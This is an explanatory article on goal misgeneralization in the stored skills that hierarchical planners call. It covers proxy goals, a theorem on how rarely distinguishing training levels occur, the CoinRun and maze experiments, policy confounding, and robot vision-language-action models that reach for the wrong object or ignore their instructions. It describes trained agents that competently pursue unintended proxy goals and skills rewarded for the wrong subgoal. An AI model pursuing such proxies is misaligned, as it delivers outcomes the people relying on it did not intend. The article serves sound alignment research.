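# Goal misgeneralization in learned skills and its effect on the plans that use them

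## Skills, planners and two ways of failing in a new situation

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to reach the wrong outcome. It can affect a whole agent, or only one of the stored skills that an agent calls on when it plans. For example, a household robot might have a planner that has to serve someone a drink in the red cup. The planner first calls a stored skill named "fetch the red cup". Throughout the skill's training, the red cup stood on the same shelf, but now it is in the dishwasher and a blue cup is in its place. The skill drives the robot to the shelf, closes the gripper neatly around the blue cup and stops. The planner treats the step as done, and the robot fills the cup and carries it to the table. The drink arrives in the wrong cup, even though the planner had the right goal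 throughout and the robot moved without any mechanical trouble.

### What a skill is

The usual formal description of such a skill is the *option*. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined it for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. An option consists of an initiation set, which lists the states in which it may start; a policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions; and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a recent survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), still uses these three parts and adds a high-level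 policy that picks among the options.

The fetching skill has the same structure. It can start when the robot is in the kitchen with an empty gripper, its policy is a neural network that turns camera images into movements of the wheels and arm, and it stops when the gripper has closed around a cup. Because any cup meets this stopping condition, the skill will end on time even if the robot has picked up the blue one.

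Skills of this kind are *cached*, a term from computing, where a cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to work them out again. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, describe the same contrast between learning agents that act on stored estimates of how good each action is and agents that use a model of the world to simulate several courses of action and compare the results. For the fetching skill, the heavy computation happened during training. Calling the skill at breakfast runs the finished policy without working out again which place is worth driving to.

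A cached policy still responds to the current state at every step, so the robot may well steer around a chair that was never there before. But training fixed the mapping from states to actions, and with it whatever that mapping steers towards. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes the general drawback of caching as relative inflexibility when the context changes, in animals as well as machines.

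### What the planner knows about it

To choose among skills, a planner needs some prediction of what each one does. In the options framework that prediction is the *skill model* (the literature usually writes "option model"), and it has two parts. Let a skill $o$ start in state $s$ at time $t$ and stop $k$ steps later, where $k$ can vary from run to run. The reward part is

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right].$$

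In words, this is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect between the start of the skill and its end, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The part that predicts states is

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

This is the chance that the skill ends in each possible state $s'$, discounted for the time it takes to get there. Because of the discount, the chances add up to less than one. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, interpret the discount as a small risk at every step that the process stops before the skill has finished.

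Botvinick and Weinstein give a more everyday example. A model of buying cinema tickets online might include a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that the show has sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs, along with how long the purchase usually takes and how pleasant it is. The model leaves out the individual mouse clicks. They call planning with such models "saltatory" because it leaps from the start of a skill to its outcome.

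A planner can then chain two skills with one line of algebra. In Silver and Ciosek's notation, $R_1$ is the first skill's expected rewards from each state, $P_1$ is the table of its discounted probabilities of ending in each state, and $R_2$ and $P_2$ are the same for the second skill. Running one after the other has expected rewards $R_1 + P_1R_2$ and end states $P_1P_2$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that the model of the fetching skill gives a 95% chance of ending with the red cup in the gripper, after 20 steps and with no reward on the way. The entry in $P_1$ is $0.95 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 0.78. A second skill sets the cup on the table in 10 steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last of them, so its entry in $R_2$ is $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. If a failed fetch earns nothing, the plan is worth $0.78 \times 0.91$, or about 0.71, which the planner calculates without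 simulating any of the 30 steps.

With many skills to choose from, the planner looks for values $V$ that satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_o \left[ r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, V(s') \right],$$

so that a state is worth whatever the best available skill earns from there, plus the discounted worth of the place where that skill ends. Sutton and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms, with eight ready-made skills that each led from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. When the planner used only single-cell movements, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. When it used the doorway skills, and the goal was itself a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

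Such a plan is guaranteed to achieve its calculated value only if the skill models are correct. In the rooms, the experimenters had supplied accurate models themselves, but the equation includes no check on whether the models are accurate. The planner treats each skill as a sealed unit, which is much of the attraction. Klissarov and colleagues define modularity as the property that an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask "without concern for exactly how it was solved". With the blue cup, however, it did matter how the skill had solved its task in training, which was by going to the shelf.

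### Nominal and actual effects

The *nominal effect* of a skill is the outcome the planner uses, as given by the skill's model, name or description. The *actual effect* is what the skill does in the current situation. At breakfast, the nominal effect was a red cup in the gripper, but the actual effect was a blue cup in the gripper. How the two differ depends on where the nominal effect came from.

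The planner's model of a skill may be learned from experience. The basic method of Sutton and colleagues runs the skill to its end many times from each state, records the end state, the reward and the time taken, and averages the results. It doesn't use any information about what the skill was intended to do. If the runs include mornings when the red cup was elsewhere, and the robot's description of the state includes the colour of the cup it holds, the model will learn to correctly predict a blue cup on such mornings. If the red cup was on its shelf in every run, the average is accurate for those mornings but gives no information about others. The choice of runs therefore matters a great deal. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a robot picks its own practice sequences, and the method can aim for an even mixture of successes and failures so that the learned model captures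 what separates them. The method assumes that the robot can observe whether a run succeeded.

Very often, however, the nominal effect is simply a declaration. Yang and colleagues note that a human expert typically has to write skill models by hand, specifying, for example, that pouring from a teapot requires holding it first and that it fills the mug. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a simpler declaration, a short label such as "pick up the can" for each skill of a kitchen robot. A language model estimated how well each label fitted as the next step towards the user's request, a learned function estimated the skill's chance of success from the current state, and the robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two. The chance of success was therefore learned, but the label defined success. Their derivation also assumes that a failed skill makes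 no progress, so it doesn't cover a skill that does something else instead.

Robot systems of 2026 still work this way. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design in terms of options. The planner is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, and it issues a command in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, carries out the command until a termination condition returns control to the planner. The condition may be a fixed timer or a *success detector*, which judges whether the robot has achieved the commanded step. The wording of the command takes the place of a separate table of predicted end states. If the command is to pick up the red mug, the predicted end state is that the robot is holding it.

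A designer can also read the nominal effect off the subgoal used in training. To train a doorway skill, for instance, one can assign a value of 1 to stopping in the target doorway and 0 to stopping in the other doorway or elsewhere outside the room. The planner's entry for the skill would then be "reaches the target doorway". In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) add a step before planning. The agent is given a subtask, learns an option that solves it, and then learns a model of that option's consequences to plan with. The model describes what the trained skill does, which may differ from what the subtask rewarded. A system that skips the modelling stage in effect assumes that training worked, and that it worked for every kitchen. This assumption is harmless in a small environment with fully known rules, where an algorithm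 can compute a skill and its exact model together, but there is no such assurance for a network trained on camera images.

### Incompetence, wrong goals and wrong rewards

Some skills fail to produce their nominal effect because they stop working. Klissarov and colleagues mention a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a rigid door-opening skill may be unable to perform. This is a *capability failure*, in which the system stops acting competently towards any goal in a new situation.

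The skill that brought the blue cup was competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term goal misgeneralization for this case, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. The paper's best-known agent learned to run to the end of a game level instead of to the coin that had always been there in training. The *intended goal* is the outcome that training was for, here a red cup in the gripper. A *proxy goal* is a different outcome that coincided with it in training, such as holding whatever stands on that shelf. The skill looks faultless except in a *distinguishing situation*, where pursuing the proxy gives a worse result than pursuing the intended goal. (The phrase follows the "distinguishing levels" of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization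 via Minimax Regret* (2025).)

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or desires it. In one of their experiments, a single agent failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated penalties. It would have scored roughly zero by standing still, so its competence made the result worse. In an agent with a planner, a misdirected skill can also be harder to detect, because it can finish on schedule, whereas a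 broken skill often leaves a trace such as a timeout or an empty gripper.

Definitions differ on where to draw the line between the two failures. Shah and colleagues add a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not, which is that the system must be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new situation. Suppose the red cup is now on a shelf too high for the arm, and the robot again returns with the blue one. This is goal misgeneralization under the looser definition but a capability failure under the stricter one. The planner receives a blue cup either way, but the distinction matters for repairing the robot, because more training with moved cups won't enable the arm to reach the shelf.

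Both failures can occur even when the reward was correct. They differ from a *misspecified reward*, where the designers rewarded the wrong thing and the system learned to deliver it. Scoring the new outcome with the training reward shows which fault occurred. If the designers had rewarded the robot for holding any cup, the blue cup would earn full reward, and the error would be theirs. If they had rewarded only the red cup, the blue cup would earn nothing, and the error would lie in what the skill learned from correct feedback. Correcting the reward function helps only in the first case, because in the second it was already correct.

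In an agent with two levels, either the skill or the planner can have the wrong goal. In the breakfast example it was the skill. The planner was pursuing the right result, but the skill it called produced a different one. Now suppose that during the planner's training, the person who asked for a drink always sat at the head of the table. The planner might then have learned to serve whoever sits there. Even if every skill worked as intended, the robot would still put the red cup in front of the wrong person when someone seated elsewhere asked for it. Retraining the fetching skill would not fix this robot, just as changing the planner's goal would not have fixed the first one.

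## How a skill comes to pursue a proxy goal

The fetching skill drove to the shelf even though its reward had been correct throughout training. Suppose it had practised on a thousand mornings, and the robot received a reward of 1 whenever it stopped with the red cup in its gripper and 0 otherwise. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm used only the movements and the rewards that followed them to adjust the network, making movements that had led to a reward more likely. If the red cup was on the shelf every morning, "go to the red cup" and "go to whatever is on the shelf" produced the same movements and the same rewards, so the feedback couldn't favour either goal.

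Shah and colleagues describe this in terms of two settings of a network's parameters that score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and partly on the learner's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns before others.

They also give a small example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices, and it represents her preferences as three weights, on price, stops and night travel. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both choices the assistant has seen, she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night and wasn't the cheapest. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 reproduce both choices equally well, because the penalty on stops is large enough to decide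 both. When the options change, an assistant with those weights books the flight Alice would like least, since it treats a high price and a night departure as advantages.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, because an agent that practises in too uniform a setting tends to memorise a sequence of moves that fails anywhere else. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, so the outcome depends mostly on the learner's biases. Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to favour a proxy that relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or one that occurs more often and so gives it more to learn from. For the fetching skill, the position of a shelf that never moves is probably easier to learn than the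 difference between two cups.

### Distinguishing situations and Theorem 1

In a real kitchen, the red cup would occasionally stand somewhere else, and on those mornings the skill would earn nothing for going to the shelf. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal account of how rare such mornings must be for a proxy to survive training. It uses the word *level* for one complete set-up of the environment, such as one morning's arrangement of the kitchen. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return, meaning the total discounted reward, that policy $\pi$ collects in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

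$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Practice in a non-distinguishing level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy well. The kitchen is non-distinguishing when the red cup is on its shelf, but distinguishing when the red cup is in the dishwasher and the blue one is on the shelf.

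Training and deployment then differ in how often each kind of level occurs. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. Because training is finite, the account also allows it to stop at any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within an absolute margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

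Under Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

$$V^R(\pi;\text{training}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{training}) - \varepsilon,$$

$$V^R(\pi;\text{deployment}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{deployment}) - \beta C.$$

The proof constructs the policy, which pursues the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels it loses no return. In distinguishing levels it pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than $C$, though it can lose at most 1, the whole return. Distinguishing levels make up only a share $\alpha$ of training, so the average return it loses in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the margin. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

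If the red cup is away from its shelf on ten of the thousand mornings, $\alpha$ is 0.01. A perfect skill would average 1. A skill that always goes to the shelf earns 1 on 990 mornings and 0 on ten, an average of 0.99, so it passes if training stops within 0.01 of the best return. In a household where the red cup is elsewhere on nine mornings out of ten, the same skill would average 0.1, even though the robot drives and grips just as well. In training, a skill that looks for the red cup but drops it on 2% of mornings would average 0.98, so anyone choosing between the two skills by their returns would keep the one that pursues the proxy.

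If $\alpha$ is zero, the theorem holds even for $\varepsilon = 0$. Perfect optimisation then does not rule out the proxy goal, because no training situation penalises pursuing it.

The theorem establishes that a misdirected policy *can* pass, and it leaves open whether training will find one. The paper sets inductive bias aside on purpose. It also assumes that the reward is right in the rare distinguishing levels, which are just the cases that a designer is most likely to have overlooked. (A second theorem bounds the loss for training that seeks out the levels where the policy falls furthest short.)

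The required share varied widely in the paper's experiments in small grid worlds. In one, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. After ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse still headed for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training worked once about 1% of the levels had the cheese off the dish. These results don't give designers a generally safe percentage, because the required share depends on how easily the particular learner picks up the particular proxy.

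### The coin and maze experiments

The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning date from 2022. Langosco and colleagues trained fairly small networks to play simple video games from screen images, typically on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end of the level.

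The 100,000 levels varied widely in terrain and enemies, which is why the agent's abilities carried over, but the coin's position did not vary. When the experimenters retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agents made the mistake far less often, and increasing that percentage reduced the mistake further.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. Agents that had never trained with a displaced coin missed it slightly less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. They fixed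 this by spreading coins over the last fifth of the level during training, after which agents collected coins placed anywhere.

In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they tested it with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a proxy despite some contrary evidence in training, as Theorem 1 allows.

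In the second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was no longer a clue. In the test, it could go to a yellow gem or a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape, so this result is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines.

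### Which proxy a learner picks up

It would be useful to know in advance which of several proxies a skill will learn. The details of the set-up mattered a great deal to the 89% result, so it may not show that networks favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each image before the network receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

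Most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way computers store colour, as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the green grid will also go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. This explains much, but not all, of the variation between agents.

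The grid an agent came to rely on was arbitrary and could change when the experimenters repeated the same training with a different random seed. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seed, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two training runs with the same recipe and the same score may therefore give a skill library skills with different proxies, so a test of one skill is weak evidence about a retrained copy.

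Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different goal object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting.

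Shape generally outweighed colour in these agents, the reverse of the 2022 result, although both studies used mazes, similar image-processing networks and the same family of training algorithm. The rule that a learner will favour the simpler feature is therefore hard to use for prediction, because someone first has to find out which features are simple for the network in question.

Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second and interfered with learning new ones. In a simple case of Brown and Young's mathematical model, all features are equally easy to learn. An object's worth is the sum of its colour value and its shape value. Training raises the worth of the current goal object to a fixed ceiling, say 4, and splits the increase equally between its two features. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to crosses. If the next goal is a red ring, red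 already supplies 2 of the 4, so training adds only 1 to each feature, leaving red at 3 and rings at 1. Training on red rings alone would have given rings 2. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a blue ring, it will more often choose the cross, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching a ring.

The study used only one random seed for each training history, and a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted nearly as well. Still, the persistence matters for stored skills, because developers often train them in stages too.

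### Short episodes

A proxy can also arise because training ends too soon. In the Monster Gridworld of Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no point, and the collision removes both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and concentrate on apples once the monsters are gone.

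Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "collect shields when there are monsters" and "always put shields first" produce nearly the same behavior. After that, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields they no longer needed, and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the monster-free stage during training and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

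The agents with short training had earned points for eating apples, and no agent had ever earned a point for picking up a shield. Their training therefore contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but too little of the reward depended on it. The failure was only partial, since these agents still ate some apples. The test used the same rules and objects as training and only let the agents run for longer. The agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying monsters.

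### Why skills are exposed to proxies

All the agents so far were flat, meaning a single policy chose every movement without a planner above it. These experiments therefore did not test whether skills inside a hierarchical agent pick up proxies more often than flat agents do. The argument that they do is an inference from how people train skills.

Skills usually start from a narrow range of states. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), the system trains its skills one after another. It runs each finished skill many times, saves the simulator state at every successful ending, and can start training the next skill from these saved states. This is sensible because a skill often fails when it starts from a state it never encountered in training, as *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021)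 observed. But if a grasping skill only ever starts after a successful "go to the red cup", the object in front of the camera is always the right one. "Grasp the red cup" and "grasp whatever is in front" then always require grasping the same object, so $\alpha$ in Theorem 1 is zero.

Adding more data of the same kind won't help. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested household robot skills in simulation. Starting from tidy states taken from human demonstrations, the grasping skill succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts. When each skill had to start from wherever the previous one had left the robot, the robot completed on average only about a fifth of the planned steps. Most of these were capability failures, so they aren't evidence of proxy goals, but they show how narrow the training states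 were. Rui and colleagues suspect that more data from the same tidy states would add examples where the skills already work, without covering the states where they fail.

There is direct evidence that a fixed start can teach flat agents a misleading shortcut. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents to fetch a key near one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end, always starting them at the key's end. Once the agents had learned the shortest route, they always had the key by the time they were far along the corridor, so they could rely on their position instead of keeping track of the key. When the experimenters started them near the door, performance collapsed. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a version in which the agent can observe whether it holds the key, but an agent that relies on its location still walks to the door without it.

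Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading correlation. An agent that wandered at random would often reach the far end without the key. When an agent was trained with one common algorithm, its performance from unusual positions at first improved along with its ordinary performance, then fell as it settled on one route. Developers typically train a skill until its performance levels off and then store it, so they may be storing it when it relies most on such a shortcut.

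Whether the corridor agent has a wrong *goal* is debatable. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of reaching the door, which would meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization if the agent could still fetch the key. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* distinguishes shortcuts in a policy from shortcuts in the goal, and cites Suau and colleagues' work as a contrast. The classification makes little difference to a planner left with a robot at a locked door.

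Skills also train over short stretches. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the higher level trains on a broad mixture of near, distant and random goals, while the lower level trains mostly on target states a short way ahead. The parallel with Monster Gridworld is inexact, because a skill usually runs only briefly when the agent uses it, too. The problem arises when the agent calls the skill late in a long task, after earlier steps have changed the surroundings. For example, a shield-collecting skill trained only in the first 25 steps could encounter an empty grid at step 150, even if it then ran for just ten steps.

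When there are few commands, the scene may also happen to predict the command during training. Rui and colleagues' library has nine skill types, such as "pick up from" and "open door", which take object names as arguments. If the command in every training scene with a red cup was to pick up the cup, a skill could ignore the command and act on the scene alone without losing any reward. It would lose reward only if the same scene appeared with different commands. Such a skill has poor *steerability*, meaning that its behaviour doesn't change as it should when the command changes.

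Developers often freeze a skill after training, so it keeps repeating its mistake no matter how often the mistake goes unrewarded. *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for long robot tasks, describes the usual practice as running already learned skills in sequence. It lists the ability to keep fine-tuning those skills as one of the strong assumptions that limit existing methods.

In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became skilled, it chopped nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time, but it kept learning and eventually left enough standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered, so continued learning helps only if the damage is reversible. If Brown and Young's results carry over to skills, later fine-tuning may also leave part of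 an old proxy in place.

Goal misgeneralization may be easier to prevent in a skill than in a whole agent, because a skill has a much smaller job. A developer who suspects that the skill is using location as a proxy can easily move the cups around in a simulator. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just two per cent of training levels substantially reduced how often the agent missed it. But the developer has to think of the right variation, and a narrow task offers few chances to notice a proxy that no one suspected.

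### Skills with the wrong subgoal

Some skills bring about the wrong outcome because they were rewarded for it. In many hierarchical agents, the higher level picks a subgoal and the lower level is rewarded for approaching it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the lower level may be unable to reach the subgoal. If so, we can infer little from the failure about what the skill learned to pursue.

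*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) criticises a different fault in most skill-discovery methods, which reward the agent for reproducing an entire state. For a robot taking a cup from a cluttered table, the subgoal would then include the position of every object. If the robot pushes a plate back to its earlier place before lifting the cup, the skill earns full reward, even though the user may find the extra step pointless or even harmful. More varied practice would only make the skill better at putting the plate back.

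*Going Beyond State-Reaching* instead trains classifiers to recognise the relevant part of a state and uses their output as the skill's reward. This can blur the distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. A classifier also learns from examples, and if the red cup was always the cup on the shelf in those examples, it might accept any cup from the shelf. The blue cup would then earn full reward, so the reward is misspecified, but the error comes from the same kind of coincidence that produces proxy goals.

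## Robot skills that reach for the wrong thing

The coin and maze experiments used agents in small video games, but robot planners often call on VLAs, which learn movements by copying human demonstrations. A VLA can fail much as the cup-fetching skill did, with the arm moving smoothly to the wrong object. The skill may be pursuing a proxy goal, or it may just be replaying a movement from training. A replayed movement breaks down when the arm starts somewhere unusual or something gets in its way, so a planner would encounter erratic failures. A skill with a proxy goal reaches the wrong result from almost anywhere, so its failures would be consistent.

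In most experiments on this question, the experimenters give the robot commands themselves instead of using a planner, so the results concern only the skill. The skill is usually trained on demonstrations, without a reward. If the soup is always in the same spot in those demonstrations, the robot could learn to reach for either the soup or the spot, the same ambiguity as with the red cup on its shelf.

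### Telling a wrong goal from a memorised movement

Langosco and colleagues test for goal-directed behaviour by comparing two explanations of a path. One is that the path came from an *agent*, which heads for some goal. The other is that it came from a *device*, which follows a fixed rule from its current observation to an action. For a path $\tau$, the two explanations give the probabilities

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

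Here $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the chance that an agent with goal $R$ would take this path, and $\eta(R)$ is how plausible that goal was beforehand. The second sum is the same calculation over every possible rule $d$. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

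Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent explanation treated every accessible square as an equally likely goal and allowed for some random moves. The device could observe only the kind of square directly ahead of it. A script, not a trained network, generated four types of path. The table's two middle columns give negative log probabilities, so the explanation with the smaller number fits better.

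| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual square, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path meets one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

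Under the test, the path to the old square counts as goal-directed, and the low reward shows that the goal is wrong. A remembered location therefore counts as a goal if the policy heads there from wherever it starts, but a remembered route doesn't, because the policy fails anywhere off that route. The two would look identical from the usual starting square, so telling them apart requires changing something along the way.

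The calculation is hard to apply to a robot. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say in advance how plausible each goal is, and that the sums soon become intractable in large environments. An informal version is still useful, which is to check whether the arm adjusts its movement when the surroundings change and still brings about the same wrong outcome.

Shah and colleagues' extra condition is that the intended goal was still within the system's abilities. To apply it, they provisionally call a system capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well in little time compared with teaching it from scratch. Rewording the prompt or retraining briefly on a little data would count as tuning. By this test, a robot arm that reaches for the wrong object was already capable of reaching for the right one if a light adjustment is enough to redirect it.

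### Grasping at air

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible shifts in where the objects start, so a robot could score well from memory. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, although the instruction still named the dressing. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still went for the dressing.

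Three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5, scored above 90% on the original tasks, but their success fell sharply when the target object was moved. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models recall action sequences and layouts by rote. Grasping at air does suggest a replayed movement, since a skill directed at any object, right or wrong, would have had nothing to grasp there. But none of these changes altered the arm's starting position, and from its usual start, a replayed movement looks the same as competent movement to a remembered place. The demonstrations also don't establish whether a minor adjustment would have sent the arm to the right object. They are good evidence that the skills' actual effects differ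 from their nominal effects, but weak evidence about why.

The benchmark's scores for changed instructions also need some care. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the benchmark's released code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the changed one, an error the maintainers have acknowledged. Failures scored this way don't show that the robot ignored the changed instruction, because the robot never received it.

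The drops were still large after the error was corrected. π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 99% of ordinary trials, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 11% to 53% when the instruction asked for something new and 9% to 47% when objects swapped places. In the group where π0.5 succeeded in 11% of trials, a scripted controller that knew every object's position completed 90 of 100, so the tasks were feasible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to the benchmark, also found large weaknesses in models that scored well on ordinary trials.

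### When the scene gives the task away

A robot may keep acting when given a meaningless instruction because it never needed the instruction in training. In a pilot test for *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on camera images alone, without instructions, and ran it on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions.

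The comparison was repeated on LIBERO. In three of its four groups of tasks, each scene goes with a single task, and the image-only model did about as well as the full one. In one of these groups it scored 99.6%, against 98.8% for the full model. In the fourth group, where ten tasks share a scene, the image-only model succeeded in 9.8% of trials, about what a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The full model, with instructions, succeeded in 97.4%.

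Lian and colleagues express the problem as a limit on information. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known, and the right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If a cabinet in view always means that the instruction is to open it, the right side is zero, and the robot can ignore the words without performing worse. The same is true of a skill that only ever receives one command in scenes with a red cup.

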